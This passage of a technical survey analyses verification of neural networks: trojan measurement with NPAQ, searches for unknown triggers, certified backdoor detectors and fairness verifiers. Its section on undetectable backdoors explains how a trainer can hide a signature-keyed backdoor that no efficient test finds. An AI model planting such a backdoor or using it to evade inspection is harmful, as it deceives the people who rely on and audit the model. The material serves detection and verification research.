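For the network with 100 neurons, the count fell by a factor of 64 while the attack worked better on real digits. The largest network labeled a quarter of all images with the trigger as "5", but the attack barely worked on test images, about a tenth of which are fives anyway.

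Counting error does not explain most of the mismatches. A mismatch is real if the stage with the best test result truly has a lower count than some other stage. Under NPAQ's guarantee, the two estimates must differ by a factor of at least 3.24 to confirm this, and three of the ten mismatches do. If the estimates are within 20% of the truth, as they were in the 2023 robustness comparison, a factor of 1.5 is enough, and nine of the ten are real.

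The study lacks a control, however. The count includes images that would get the target label without the trigger, and Baluta and colleagues report no counts for the networks before the attack. Each of the ten labels gets 10% of all images on average, and a network may favour one label on meaningless inputs. A better measure would be the number of images whose label changes to the target when the trigger replaces the original four pixels. Like fairness properties, this measure requires two copies of the network in one formula.

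### Almost every counted image is noise

Very few of the $2^{96}$ images look like digits. Suppose we stamp the trigger on all 70,000 MNIST images and call an image realistic if it differs from one of them in at most ten of the other 96 pixels. Even this generous definition covers at most $8.9 \times 10^{17}$ images, or one in 89 billion of the total. A trojan that worked on every realistic image and no others would have a share of about $10^{-11}$, so it would look like a complete failure by NPAQ's measure.

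Baluta and colleagues conclude that a trojan's effectiveness outside the test distribution can differ significantly from its effectiveness on test images. That is true, but an attacker is unlikely to use a trojan on random noise, because an attacker who can submit noise to the network can try random images until one gets the target label, without any trigger. Letters, or digits in unusual handwriting, would better test whether the attack generalizes.

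The share measured on test images can also have a statistical guarantee. With 10,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's bound puts the measured share within 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. This guarantee applies to digits like those in MNIST rather than to the noise that NPAQ's guarantee covers.

Counting was unnecessary even for noise images, because random sampling would have been enough. The smallest share that NPAQ reported is 0.15%, so a tester who tried 4,000 random images with the trigger would expect six to get the target label. The resulting estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true share about 80% of the time, which matches NPAQ's guarantee, and the test takes less than a second. Larger shares need fewer images.

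### Which inputs does a guarantee cover?

A guaranteed failure rate holds for one distribution of inputs. Moving it to another distribution requires a limit on how much the two differ. Suppose a network fails at rate $p$ under a distribution $D$, and no input is more than $c$ times as likely under $D'$ as under $D$. Then its failure rate under $D'$ is

$$p' = \sum_{x\ \text{fails}} D'(x) \;\le\; c \sum_{x\ \text{fails}} D(x) = c\,p.$$

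The constant $c$ is 4 when an attacker changes one pixel under the pixel-flipping noise of the previous section, but about $8.9 \times 10^{10}$ when $D$ is uniform over all $2^{96}$ images, which are mostly noise, and $D'$ is uniform over the realistic ones. Proving this way that fewer than 1% of realistic images fail requires a failure rate below about $10^{-13}$ on all images. NPAQ would be well suited to checking for a rate that low, but the network would have to be almost perfect on noise as well, and every share in the trojan study is at least ten billion times too high for this proof.

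A better solution is to build the realistic distribution into the count. Weighted model counting assigns a weight to each value of each variable, multiplies the weights within each solution, and adds up the products. If pixel $i$ is white with probability $q_i$, independently of the others, the weighted count is the probability of the property:

$$\Pr[P] = \sum_{x\ \text{satisfies}\ P}\ \prod_i w_i(x_i), \qquad w_i(1) = q_i,\quad w_i(0) = 1-q_i.$$

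NPAQ does not support weights, but adding them would not require a new counter. Baluta and colleagues cite work by Chakraborty, Fried, Meel and Vardi that converts weighted counting into ordinary counting. If a pixel $x$ is white in a quarter of real images, we can add two new bits, $a$ and $b$, with the constraint $x \Leftrightarrow (a \land b)$, and count the values of $a$ and $b$ instead of $x$. Only one of their four combinations makes the pixel white, so the ordinary count gives white a weight of 1/4. With eight bits per pixel, the probabilities can be any multiple of 1/256. However, 100 pixels then need 800 input bits, which makes the random XOR constraints eight times as long.

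Weights on individual pixels still do not produce realistic images, because the pixels of a real digit depend on one another. Drawing each pixel independently with the right frequency gives a speckled average of all ten digits. A generator, a function $g$ that turns random bits $z$ into images, would be more realistic. If $g$ were a binarized network, NPAQ's encoding could describe it, and the counter could estimate how many values of $z$ produce an image with the property. The guarantee would cover the generator's images, so its relevance would depend on how realistic they are. Counting would be worthwhile only for rare events, because sampling from the generator would be enough to estimate how often common ones occur.

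### Searching for an unknown trigger

NPAQ requires the trigger as part of the property, so it can only measure an attack that the user already knows about. Someone who downloads a network from an untrusted source does not know the trigger, or whether there is one.

Suppose the trigger is a patch of 3 by 3 pixels on a full-size MNIST image, with 256 brightness levels per pixel. With 676 positions and $256^9$ patterns, there are about $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ possible patches. By Hoeffding's bound and the union bound, about 12,300 random images are enough to estimate the success rate of every patch to within five percentage points, with 99% confidence for all of them at once. The hard part is searching so many patches for the one with the highest success rate.

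In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) proved how hard this search is in the worst case. A robustness verifier checks a single "for all" claim. A trojan detector must decide whether there is a trigger that gives every input carrying it the target label. For ordinary networks and triggers with a finite set of pixel values, the extra "there is" moves the problem up to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. So no method can always solve it with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier unless the hierarchy collapses, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

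### Ruling out small patches

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, combined random sampling with verification to show that a network has no effective trigger of a given size. The same patch must work at the same position on every image, and its success rate is the share of test images that it turns into the target label. To rule out success rates of $\theta$ or more, the method works as follows:

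1. Draw $K$ random test images.
2. For each position of the patch, let the patch's pixels take any value and compute outer limits on the network's outputs, as ERAN does. For each image, this gives conditions that a successful patch must meet.
3. Use a solver to check whether a single patch could meet the conditions for all $K$ images. If this is impossible at every position, the set is safe.
4. Otherwise, search for a patch that really does fool all $K$ images. If it also reaches a success rate of $\theta$ on the whole test set, report it and stop.
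5. Repeat with new sets until Wald's test decides whether sets are safe often enough.

The threshold for "often enough" is $1-\theta^K$, which is 41% for $\theta = 0.9$ and $K = 5$. If a patch with a success rate of at least $\theta$ exists, it fools the network on $K$ random images at once with probability at least $\theta^K$, so a set of $K$ images is safe with probability at most $1-\theta^K$. If sets are safe more often than that, no such patch exists.

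In Pham and Sun's worked example, the target label "0" took 95 rounds, exactly the number Wald's test requires at their settings when every set is safe. The label "2" took 188 rounds, which implies that the method failed to prove about 55 of the sets safe.

The test is much slower than necessary because Pham and Sun set it to distinguish a probability of 40% from one of 42%. If an effective patch existed, the probability of six safe sets in a row would be at most $0.41^6$, or 0.5%, so six rounds without a failure are enough for 99% confidence. The next table compares calculated results for the two tests when every set is safe.

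| Success rate to rule out | Images per set | Rounds with Wald's test | Rounds with a clean-record test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 95 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 150 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 155 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 206 | 41 |

This matters because many of their runs reached the time limit. They tried the full method on six small networks with ten target labels and the four settings in the table, for 240 tasks in all. With $\theta = 0.9$ and $K = 5$, it cleared three networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. The other settings need more rounds and mostly cleared fewer. If the chance of error is at most 1% for each label, the chance of at least one error across all ten can be up to 10% by the union bound.

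A larger experiment used 51 networks and one fixed set of 100 test images. The method proved that 455 of 510 combinations of network and label were safe. This result is weaker because it only rules out patches that fool every eligible image in the set. A network proved safe could still have a patch that fools all but one of them.

Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks on data in which a fifth of the images carried a white square. The attack succeeded in 33 of them, and the search recovered the exact square each time, in 50 seconds on average. This was an easy test because they searched only with images on which the square was known to work.

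The search also found patches with a success rate of at least 80% for two labels on a network trained on clean data. A working trigger therefore does not prove that someone planted it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which detectors may mistake "natural vulnerabilities" in clean networks for trojans.

The guarantee covers only the 10,000 test images, because Pham and Sun define the success rate on that set. It also does not cover triggers that vary from image to image.

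### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors. Their example is a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejected application into an accepted one by changing a few bits, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

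One construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The network contains a hidden check for a valid signature in the input's least important bits, and changes its output if it finds one. Someone who can only run the network cannot find a single input on which it differs from the same network without the check, because that would mean forging a signature. Valid signatures must also be extremely rare, because if one random input in a million had one, a million guesses would break the scheme. Random testing therefore fails to find the trojan.

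Solution counting does not solve this problem. Suppose a defender had both the original network and the altered one, and wrote a formula for the inputs on which they differ. Any solution the SAT solver found would be a forged signature. If the signature scheme is secure, the solver would not finish in any reasonable time, although the counter's guarantee would still hold.

Inspecting the weights could still expose the hidden check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give other constructions that remain undetectable even to someone who sees all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the honest training algorithm on the honest data and only tampers with the random numbers that it uses. These results depend on several assumptions:

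- The detector must run in polynomial time.
- Certain problems must be hard, such as finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlies modern cryptography.
- The network must have a single hidden layer, with random weights from a known distribution.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that pretrained networks do not meet the last condition, because nobody knows the distribution of their weights in closed form.

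Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to deep networks. Their backdoored and honest networks have nearly the same distribution of weights, so even a detector with unlimited computing power does only slightly better than guessing. The construction requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers to roughly preserve distances. Its backdoor lets the attacker find two different inputs with almost the same output, rather than force a chosen label. They also note a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions for which the detector sees the weights: an outsider without the key can find adversarial inputs at least as strong as those the backdoor provides.

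These results do not contradict Pham and Sun's. A fixed patch that works on most images is a much simpler attack than a change that depends on a secret key and on the input. Wurm adds that neither the cryptographic result nor his own implies the other, because his concerns the hardest networks and the cryptographic one concerns backdoors that an attacker can plant.

If detection can fail, a buyer can try to make backdoors harmless instead. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the trainer prove that it ran the agreed algorithm with trusted random numbers. They also suggest adding noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing, but this requires a known limit on how much the attacker changes the input. They show that retraining the network for a while can fail to remove signature-based backdoors.

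### Detectors with a certified error rate

Certified detectors give guarantees for narrower classes of attack. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) introduced the first one for whole networks. The detector takes one image from each class, adds Gaussian noise many times, and records how often each label appears. The labels should appear about equally often in a clean network, but a trojaned network should produce the target label more often because noisy images sometimes land near images with the trigger.

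The guarantee follows from the same inequality as randomized smoothing. Suppose noisy copies of an image with the trigger get the target label with probability at least $\pi$, and the trigger changes the image by a distance of at most $\Delta$. Noisy copies of the original image then get the target label with probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\pi) - \Delta/\sigma)$. The detector must raise an alarm if this exceeds its threshold $s$, which means

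$$\Delta < \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(\pi) - \Phi^{-1}(s)\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $\pi = 0.95$ and $s = 0.4$, for example, the detector is guaranteed to detect any trigger with a change smaller than 0.95. An attacker can escape the guarantee with a larger trigger or one that is more sensitive to noise. For random triggers of length up to 0.75, Xiang and colleagues certified detection of 98%, 84%, 98% and 40% of the attacks on four image datasets, with false-alarm rates of 0%, 0%, 6% and 10%.

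The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a method that ranks a new score among scores from known clean cases. If the new case is clean and comes from the same distribution, every rank is equally likely. So a detector that flags only the most extreme 5% of ranks has a false-alarm rate of about 5%, whatever the distribution.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, apply this method to individual training images. They flag an image if noise changes the network's output unusually little, because a trigger tends to dominate the prediction. With 100 clean images for calibration and a nominal rate of 5%, their theorem limits false alarms to 6%. But they measured false alarm rates of up to 24% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, 30% on CIFAR-10 and 31% on TinyImageNet.

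Two problems could contribute to this gap. Lin and colleagues state the limit for any given calibration set, but conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over calibration sets. At these settings, the rate typically varies by about two percentage points from set to set, which is too little to explain 30%. A more likely cause is that the clean images under inspection do not follow the same distribution as the calibration images, in which case the guarantee does not apply. For instance, the network has trained on the images under inspection, which may make its predictions on them more stable.

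Attackers can also adapt by using weaker triggers on more of the training images. When Lin and colleagues tested this, the detector still caught 99.7% of the altered images in a balanced dataset, but only 46.5% when the largest class had 200 times as many images as the smallest.

Other detectors from 2026 rely on the same assumption. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) calibrates on suspected poisoned samples, so it limits the rate of missed attacks instead of false alarms. *IDEA* (2026), a detector for agents that operate graphical interfaces, reports that none of the six earlier methods it was compared with had a finite-sample limit on false alarms.

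*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a case where calibration failed on whole models. Its detector produced no false alarms on clean models trained in the usual way, but it flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes before the comparison removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that test.

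## What do the counts say about fairness?

Baluta and colleagues also used NPAQ to measure how often their census networks' income predictions depend on a sensitive feature such as gender. They compared the predictions for pairs of records that differ only in that feature.

### Two copies of one network

Let $z$ be the bits that encode all the other features, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be two values of the sensitive feature, such as "female" and "male". This formula describes the records for which the prediction is high with $s_1$ and low with $s_2$:

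$$(y_1 = f(z, s_1)) \land (y_2 = f(z, s_2)) \land y_1 = \text{HIGH} \land y_2 = \text{LOW}.$$

The formula contains the network $f$ twice. Both copies use the same input variables $z$, so the two records agree on everything except the sensitive feature, whose bits are constants. Each copy has its own variables for the neurons and sorting circuits because their values can differ between the copies. The counter counts only distinct assignments to $z$, so each solution is one pair of records. A second formula counts the opposite change, and a third counts the pairs with equal predictions.

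A record has 66 bits, but some codes have no meaning. The raw counts in the study of tolerances imply that about $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ records are valid. These records form $8.5 \times 10^{18}$ pairs for gender, $3.4 \times 10^{18}$ for race (five categories), and $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ for marital status (seven categories). The marital-status count is therefore about 4% of the valid pairs, although it is only 0.13% of all $2^{66}$ bit strings.

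### How often the prediction changes

NPAQ finished all 36 counts, one for each combination of four networks, three features and three outcomes. The table gives the percentage of pairs with equal predictions (=) and with each of the two kinds of change (">" and "<" in the paper). Each of the last four columns covers one network, named by the number of neurons in each hidden layer.

| Feature changed | Outcome | 100 | 50, 20 | 100, 50 | 200, 100, 100 |
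|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married to divorced | = | 89.22 | 76.59 | 72.50 | 81.79 |
| Married to divorced | > | 0.00 | 4.09 | 4.37 | 3.81 |
| Married to divorced | < | 10.78 | 20.07 | 21.93 | 13.75 |
| Female to male | = | 89.17 | 74.94 | 80.04 | 83.86 |
| Female to male | > | 9.13 | 18.69 | 9.34 | 5.84 |
| Female to male | < | 2.07 | 6.58 | 12.11 | 10.19 |
| White to black | = | 84.87 | 79.82 | 78.23 | 82.21 |
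| White to black | > | 5.57 | 14.34 | 6.24 | 5.84 |
| White to black | < | 9.16 | 8.63 | 18.58 | 10.35 |

On average, the predictions agree for 81% of pairs. Baluta and colleagues conclude that most of their networks have a "fairness score" below 81%, but only two of the four have an average score below 81% across the three features.

The three percentages for each network and feature should add up to 100%, but the totals vary because NPAQ estimates each count separately. For the network with layers of 50 and 20 neurons, the race percentages add up to 102.8%. The 12 totals range from 98.4% to 103.1%, whereas the guarantee would allow anything from 56% to 180%. Decision diagrams could not check the fairness counts, so these totals are useful evidence that the counter was accurate. However, they mainly test the large "equal" counts, and they would not reveal an encoding error that moved pairs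 from one outcome to another, because the total would still be 100%.

Binarization itself may cause some of the changes. A neuron in the first layer is on when at least $k$ of 66 literals are true, and one of those literals comes from gender. Changing the gender switches the neuron only if exactly $k-1$ of the other 65 are true. For random bits and a $k$ near the middle, this happens about 10% of the time, so changing the gender can switch up to a tenth of the first layer. An ordinary network could learn a weight close to zero for gender, but a binarized network has to use +1 or −1, so the effects of gender disappear only if they cancel out.

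As in the study of tolerances, sampling would have been enough for nearly all of these results. The exception is the 0.00% for marital status. Because the published table rounds to two decimals, this figure could mean that no such pair exists or that up to 120 trillion do. A solver can distinguish these cases when sampling cannot.

### Which value does a network favour?

The paper is inconsistent about what ">" and "<" mean. Going by the order of the property definitions, ">" means that the first value gets the higher prediction, so a change from female to male would lower the prediction. But the ">" counts for the network with layers of 50 and 20 neurons also appear in the study of tolerances, where the caption describes them as changes from low to high. The discussion uses the caption's meaning for gender and race, but the meaning from the property definitions for marital status.

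The caption's reading is more plausible, because it implies that divorce usually lowers the predicted income, and married people in the census data do have higher incomes. On either reading, all four networks favour the same marital status, the first two networks in the table favour one gender and the last two favour the other, and the network with layers of 50 and 20 neurons favours a different race from the other three.

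As with robustness, two estimates must differ by a factor of 3.24 for the guarantee to establish which true count is larger. They differ by that much for marital status in all four networks and for gender in the one-layer network, but not in the other seven cases. If the estimates are within 20% of the true counts, the larger count is clear in all but one of the twelve cases.

### What a flip test leaves out

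The count gives equal weight to every valid record, but the dataset has only 48,842 people, or one for every 350 trillion valid records. Many of the other records describe people who don't exist. For example, the census data includes a person's role in the household, such as "husband" or "wife". Changing "female" to "male" in a wife's record produces a male wife, and changing "married" to "divorced" produces a divorced wife. The network was not trained on such records, and its predictions for them affect no one.

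A flip test also ignores features that correlate with the sensitive one. *Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2020) gives the example of a decision tree for health insurance that uses only fitness and income. Changing a person's age never changes the decision, so the tree passes a flip test. But older people in the example are less fit and have higher incomes, so the tree accepts 18% of people aged 40 or over but 72% of those under 40.

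Group fairness concerns this kind of difference. Its simplest form, demographic parity, compares the rates at which two groups get the favourable outcome. A legal guideline for hiring in the United States, the "80% rule", requires

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{offer} \mid \text{minority}]}{\Pr[\text{offer} \mid \text{majority}]} \ge 0.8 .$$

For the insurance tree, the ratio is 0.26. Computing it requires a population model, a probability distribution over people that includes how fitness and income vary with age. If fitness and income had the same distribution at every age, the tree would accept 43% of each group and the ratio would be 1.

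A network can also do well on group fairness and badly on a flip test. If the other features are independent of gender, as they are when all valid records are equally likely, the gap between the groups' rates is the difference between the shares of predictions that change in each direction. Changing the gender alters a fifth of the predictions of the network with layers of 100 and 50 neurons, but the changes in opposite directions mostly cancel, leaving a gap of 12.11 − 9.34, or about 3 percentage points.

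Making a model fair to a group can make it unfair to individuals. In *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017), Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues trained four decision trees to predict income without reading a person's sex. Three were unfair to women in population models with correlated features. The researchers then changed one of these three to reverse 15% of its low-salary decisions for women. The new tree was fair to women as a group, and its accuracy fell only from 79% to 76%. But it treated a man and a woman with the same record differently, which would be unfair under a flip test.

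### Three verifiers for group fairness

Albarghouthi and colleagues' tool, FairSquare, computes group rates as volumes. It writes the population model and the classifier as one logical formula over real numbers, whose solutions form a region. The rate is the volume of this region, weighted by how likely each point is. A solver finds boxes that lie entirely inside the region, and their total weight is a lower bound on the rate. Doing the same for the region's complement gives an upper bound. The tool stops when the bounds on the ratio of the group rates are both on the same side of the threshold.

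FairSquare's bounds are certain at every moment, with no failure probability, so any verdict it reaches is correct. Baluta and colleagues object that it converges only in the limit and does not guarantee a given precision in finite time, but scale is the more serious limitation. The 2017 version settled 32 of 39 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes for preparing the formula and another 15 for computing the volumes. The largest neural network had three inputs and two hidden neurons.

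VeriFair, a tool by Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, samples people from the population model and runs the classifier on them. It uses a bound that holds at whatever moment the tool decides to stop, which avoids the unsound early stopping described in the section on random tests. After $n$ samples, the observed rate is within

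$$\varepsilon(\delta, n) = \sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{3}{5}\ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \tfrac{5}{9}\ln(24/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the true one, with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 10,000 samples and $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is 1.8 times as wide as Hoeffding's. At $\delta = 10^{-10}$, it is only 1.2 times as wide, so early stopping costs little when the user demands very high confidence.

Suppose the sampled offer rates are 30% for men and 27% for women. With a margin of 2 points on each, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be as low as 25/32, or 0.78, so the tool can't yet decide whether the 80% rule is met. With a margin of 1 point, the ratio is at least 26/31, or 0.84, and the tool returns "fair". For a total failure probability of $10^{-10}$, this margin requires about 179,000 samples per group.

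At that failure probability, VeriFair settled all 39 of FairSquare's problems in under 200 seconds each, while FairSquare timed out on four. It also handled a classifier and a sketch generator with 16 million parameters in total. The property was equal opportunity, which compares only people who deserve the favourable outcome. Here, the classifier had to recognize dog drawings from other countries at least 85% as often as those from the United States. VeriFair needed 28,000 samples and about ten minutes to determine that the classifier failed. The true ratio was about 0.59. The samples came from networks trained to imitate each group's sketches, so the result applies to real sketches only if the imitations are good.

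Like PROVERO, VeriFair is slow near the threshold. When Bastani and colleagues lowered the required ratio to 0.60, VeriFair took 84 hours, and at 0.59 it had produced no answer after 96 hours.

Justicia, Ghosh and colleagues' tool, uses stochastic satisfiability. It encodes the classifier as a CNF formula in which each non-sensitive feature is true with a known probability, and a solver computes the probability that the formula is true. In one version, the user fixes the group. In a faster version, the solver finds the most and least favoured groups without trying them all, by searching for the values of the sensitive features that make the probability as high or as low as possible. For a decision tree on the census data, Justicia took 0.2 seconds and VeriFair took 296, while FairSquare reached the 15-minute limit. But Justicia handles only rules, decision trees and linear classifiers, and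 Ghosh and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.

The accuracy comparison with FairSquare and VeriFair is less convincing. On the insurance tree, Justicia returned a ratio of 0.25, close to the correct 0.26, while FairSquare and VeriFair both returned 0.99. Both tools accept population models in which other features depend on the sensitive one, and they should return about 0.99 if fitness and income do not depend on age. Their error therefore probably came from the population model they were given.

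As printed, Justicia's faster version has the same problem, because it uses one set of probabilities for all groups. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this version with a variant of the insurance classifier that also takes sex as an input. Their rates for the most and least favoured groups are 0.46 and 0.43, a ratio of 0.94. With separate probabilities for each age group, the rates are 0.82 and 0.19, a ratio of 0.23. The faster version therefore misses the indirect discrimination that the example was meant to show.

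Justicia can also combine sensitive features. On the census data, the ratio between the rates of the least and most favoured groups fell from about 0.9 for five racial groups to about 0.3 for 40 groups defined by race, sex and age. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as evidence that disadvantages compound. But some of the fall is automatic, because a group's rate is an average over its subgroups, so splitting groups can only lower the smallest rate and raise the largest. Estimated rates are also less reliable for small subgroups.

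### Flip tests with certain bounds

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) applies the flip test to ordinary networks with real-valued weights. For each value of the sensitive feature, the tool computes a range that is guaranteed to contain the network's outputs over a whole box of records. Every pair in the box is fair if both ranges lie on the same side of the decision threshold, and unfair if they lie on opposite sides. Otherwise, the tool splits the box and tries again.

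In one example, a hiring network takes an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and 0 to 5 years of experience. This gives 30 pairs of a woman and a man with the same score and experience. Over all 30, the output ranges from −0.2 to 2.64 for women and from −0.8 to 2.37 for men. The decision threshold is zero, which lies inside both ranges, so they don't show whether any pair gets the same decision. For scores of 4 and 5, both ranges are entirely positive, which proves 12 pairs fair. Splitting the inputs again proves the six pairs with a score of 3 fair, bringing the total to 18 of 30, or 60%.

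On 12 networks trained on the census data, FairQuant proved between 19% and 91% of inputs fair with respect to gender, in at most eight minutes per network. Fairify, an earlier tool that passes the network's exact arithmetic to a solver, proved less than 1% fair in about half an hour. But FairQuant did not prove any inputs unfair for these networks, so the rest remained undecided. For the network with only 19% proved fair, the unfair share could be anywhere from 0 to 81%. On a reoffending dataset with only six features, FairQuant left nothing undecided, even for a network with 10,000 neurons. About 2% of inputs were unfair with respect to race.

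For two of the 12 census networks, the prediction can flip on at most 9.3% of inputs. That is lower than for any of NPAQ's four networks, where changing gender altered 11% to 25% of predictions. This fits the idea that binarization makes a sensitive feature harder to ignore, but the evidence is weak because the two studies encoded the data differently.

| Tool | Test | Method | Guarantee | Largest neural network tested for fairness |
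|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPAQ | Flip | Solution counting | Within a factor of 1.8, with 80% probability | 400 hidden neurons, binarized |
| FairQuant | Flip | Output ranges over boxes | Certain bounds | 10,000 hidden neurons |
| FairSquare | Group | Weighted volumes | Certain bounds | 2 hidden neurons |
| VeriFair | Group | Random sampling | Correct verdict, with a probability the user chooses | 16 million parameters, including the generator |
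| Justicia | Group | Stochastic satisfiability | Exact for the given probabilities | None |

Newer work on flip tests mostly searches for unfair pairs or tries to prevent them. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, which, like NPAQ, joins two copies of a network. PyFair follows one path of neuron activations at a time and uses a solver to look for a pair with different labels. If it exhausts all the paths under an exact encoding without finding one, it proves that no such pair exists, but the number of paths usually grows too fast for this. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) criticizes verifiers such as Fairify for treating all unfair pairs alike, which gives developers no way to decide which to fix first.

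*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) instead starts training from a provably fair network. To show why checking fairness after training is difficult, it describes an existing census classifier whose input space had been divided into 16,000 parts. Verifying 21 of these parts took 178 minutes and found unfair pairs in 15, with the other six inconclusive. The classifier's accuracy matches that of a network in the FairQuant study, so the two are probably the same. FairQuant proved 32% of that network's inputs fair in four minutes.

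## Can failure rates be bounded for full-precision networks?

Several methods can bound or estimate how often a full-precision network fails. Proven bounds are tight only for networks with a few inputs or for easy questions. Sampling works on large image classifiers, but the sampling methods designed for very rare failures have incomplete guarantees.

### From counts to volumes

For a full-precision network, the failure rate is the probability, under the chosen input distribution $D$, of the region where the network fails:

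$$p = \int_{x\ \text{fails}} D(x)\,dx.$$

If all inputs are equally likely, this is the region's share of the total volume.

Researchers often test their tools on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each of its 45 networks takes five numbers about the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible actions, such as "strong left" and "clear of conflict". Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. The ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, replaces negative values with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

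Encoding even such a small network bit by bit is impractical because, with about 13,000 weights and thousands of logic gates for each multiplication, the formula would need tens of millions of gates, far more than NPAQ could handle. Using fewer bits shortens the formula but does not make the problem fundamentally easier, according to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026). An earlier result by Henzinger and colleagues even suggests that the yes-or-no question becomes harder, moving from NP to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

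### Counting by splitting the input space

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, defined the counting problem for general networks. Given a network $N$, a condition $P$ on its inputs and a condition $Q$ that describes a bad output, the task is to count the inputs that satisfy

$$P(x) \land Q(N(x)).$$

The violation rate is the number of violating inputs divided by the number of inputs that satisfy $P$. The inputs are placed on a grid, for example with steps of 0.001, so that these counts are finite.

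They prove that this problem is #P-complete by turning a formula with three literals per clause into a ReLU network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, $1-x$ computes a negation, and a clause with literals $q_1, q_2, q_3$ becomes

$$1 - \max(0,\ 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

This is 0 if all three literals are false and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the clauses, so its output equals the number of clauses exactly when the formula is true. The counts agree if each input is 0 or 1. They can differ on a finer grid, although Marzari and colleagues suggest that one would work too. For example, the inputs 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy the clause $x_1 \lor x_2$, which adds a solution that the formula does not have, so the property would have to exclude such inputs.

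Their exact algorithm uses an ordinary yes-or-no verifier and starts with the whole input space as one box:

1. Check whether the box contains a violation. If it does not, its count is 0.
2. Check whether the box contains an input without a violation. If it does not, every grid point in the box counts.
3. If the box contains both kinds, halve it and repeat the procedure on each half.

In one example, two inputs range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, which gives 10,201 points. The algorithm finds 8,951 violations, a rate of 87.7%.

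The algorithm is slow, taking 196 to 234 minutes on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. In two dimensions, a grid with steps of 0.001 has only about a million points, and a laptop can run such a small network on all of them in about a second. With five inputs, the grid has $10^{15}$ points, which is too many to try, and the algorithm did not finish within 24 hours.

### Following one random path

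Marzari and colleagues therefore propose a randomized method, CountingProVe, which follows a single path through the splits:

1. Sample violations in the current box and find their median along one input.
2. Split the box at the median, so that each side has roughly half of the violations.
3. Toss a coin to choose one side, and discard the other.
4. After $s$ splits, count the violations in the remaining box exactly. Multiply the result by $2^s$, then by $2^{-\beta}$ for a small $\beta > 0$.
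5. Repeat all of this $t$ times and return the smallest result.

Suppose a box has 1,000 violations, and the split puts 480 on one side and 520 on the other. Doubling the count from a randomly chosen side gives 960 or 1,040, which average 1,000. A bad split into 100 and 900 gives 200 or 1,800, but the average is still 1,000. The factor $2^{-\beta}$ lowers the average slightly below the true count.

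By Markov's inequality, the result of one repetition exceeds the true count with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$. For $\beta = 0.02$ this bound is 98.6%, which gives almost no assurance. But the smallest of 350 results is too high only if all of them are, and the probability of that is at most $2^{-0.02 \times 350} = 2^{-7}$, or 0.8%. The method thus gives a lower bound on the violation rate. Running it again on the inputs without violations gives a lower bound on the share of safe inputs, and therefore an upper bound on the violation rate.

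Marzari and colleagues treat the 0.8% as a limit on the chance that the interval as a whole is wrong, but the proof gives that limit for each end separately. By the union bound, the chance that at least one end is wrong is at most 1.6%, so their "99%" intervals have a guaranteed confidence of only 98.4%.

The next table shows some of their results. The last column, calculated from Hoeffding's bound, gives the number of random tests that would produce an interval of the same width with 99% confidence.

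| Network | Inputs | Violation rate | Time | Random tests for the same width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 32 neurons | 2 | 54.1% to 57.5% | 34 minutes | 9,300 |
| Two layers of 32 neurons | 5 | 48.6% to 52.2% | 124 minutes | 8,000 |
| Two layers of 32 neurons | 10 | 74.3% to 77.2% | 300 minutes | 11,900 |
| ACAS Xu, network 2.7 | 5 | 2.4% to 5.2% | 240 minutes | 12,900 |

Direct testing would take less than a second in each case. CountingProVe uses 1.5 to 3 million samples to find each median, more than a hundred times as many as direct testing needs in total.

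CountingProVe would still be valuable if it could show that failures are very rare, but its upper bound on the violation rate cannot get close to zero. If a network has no violations, the lower bound on the safe share of inputs is typically at most $2^{-0.02}$, or 98.6%, so the upper bound on the violation rate is at least 1.4%. In a test of a property that every ACAS Xu network satisfies, the upper bounds for the first five networks were between 2.3% and 2.9%. Lowering this minimum from 1.4% to 0.1% would take about 4,900 repetitions instead of 350.

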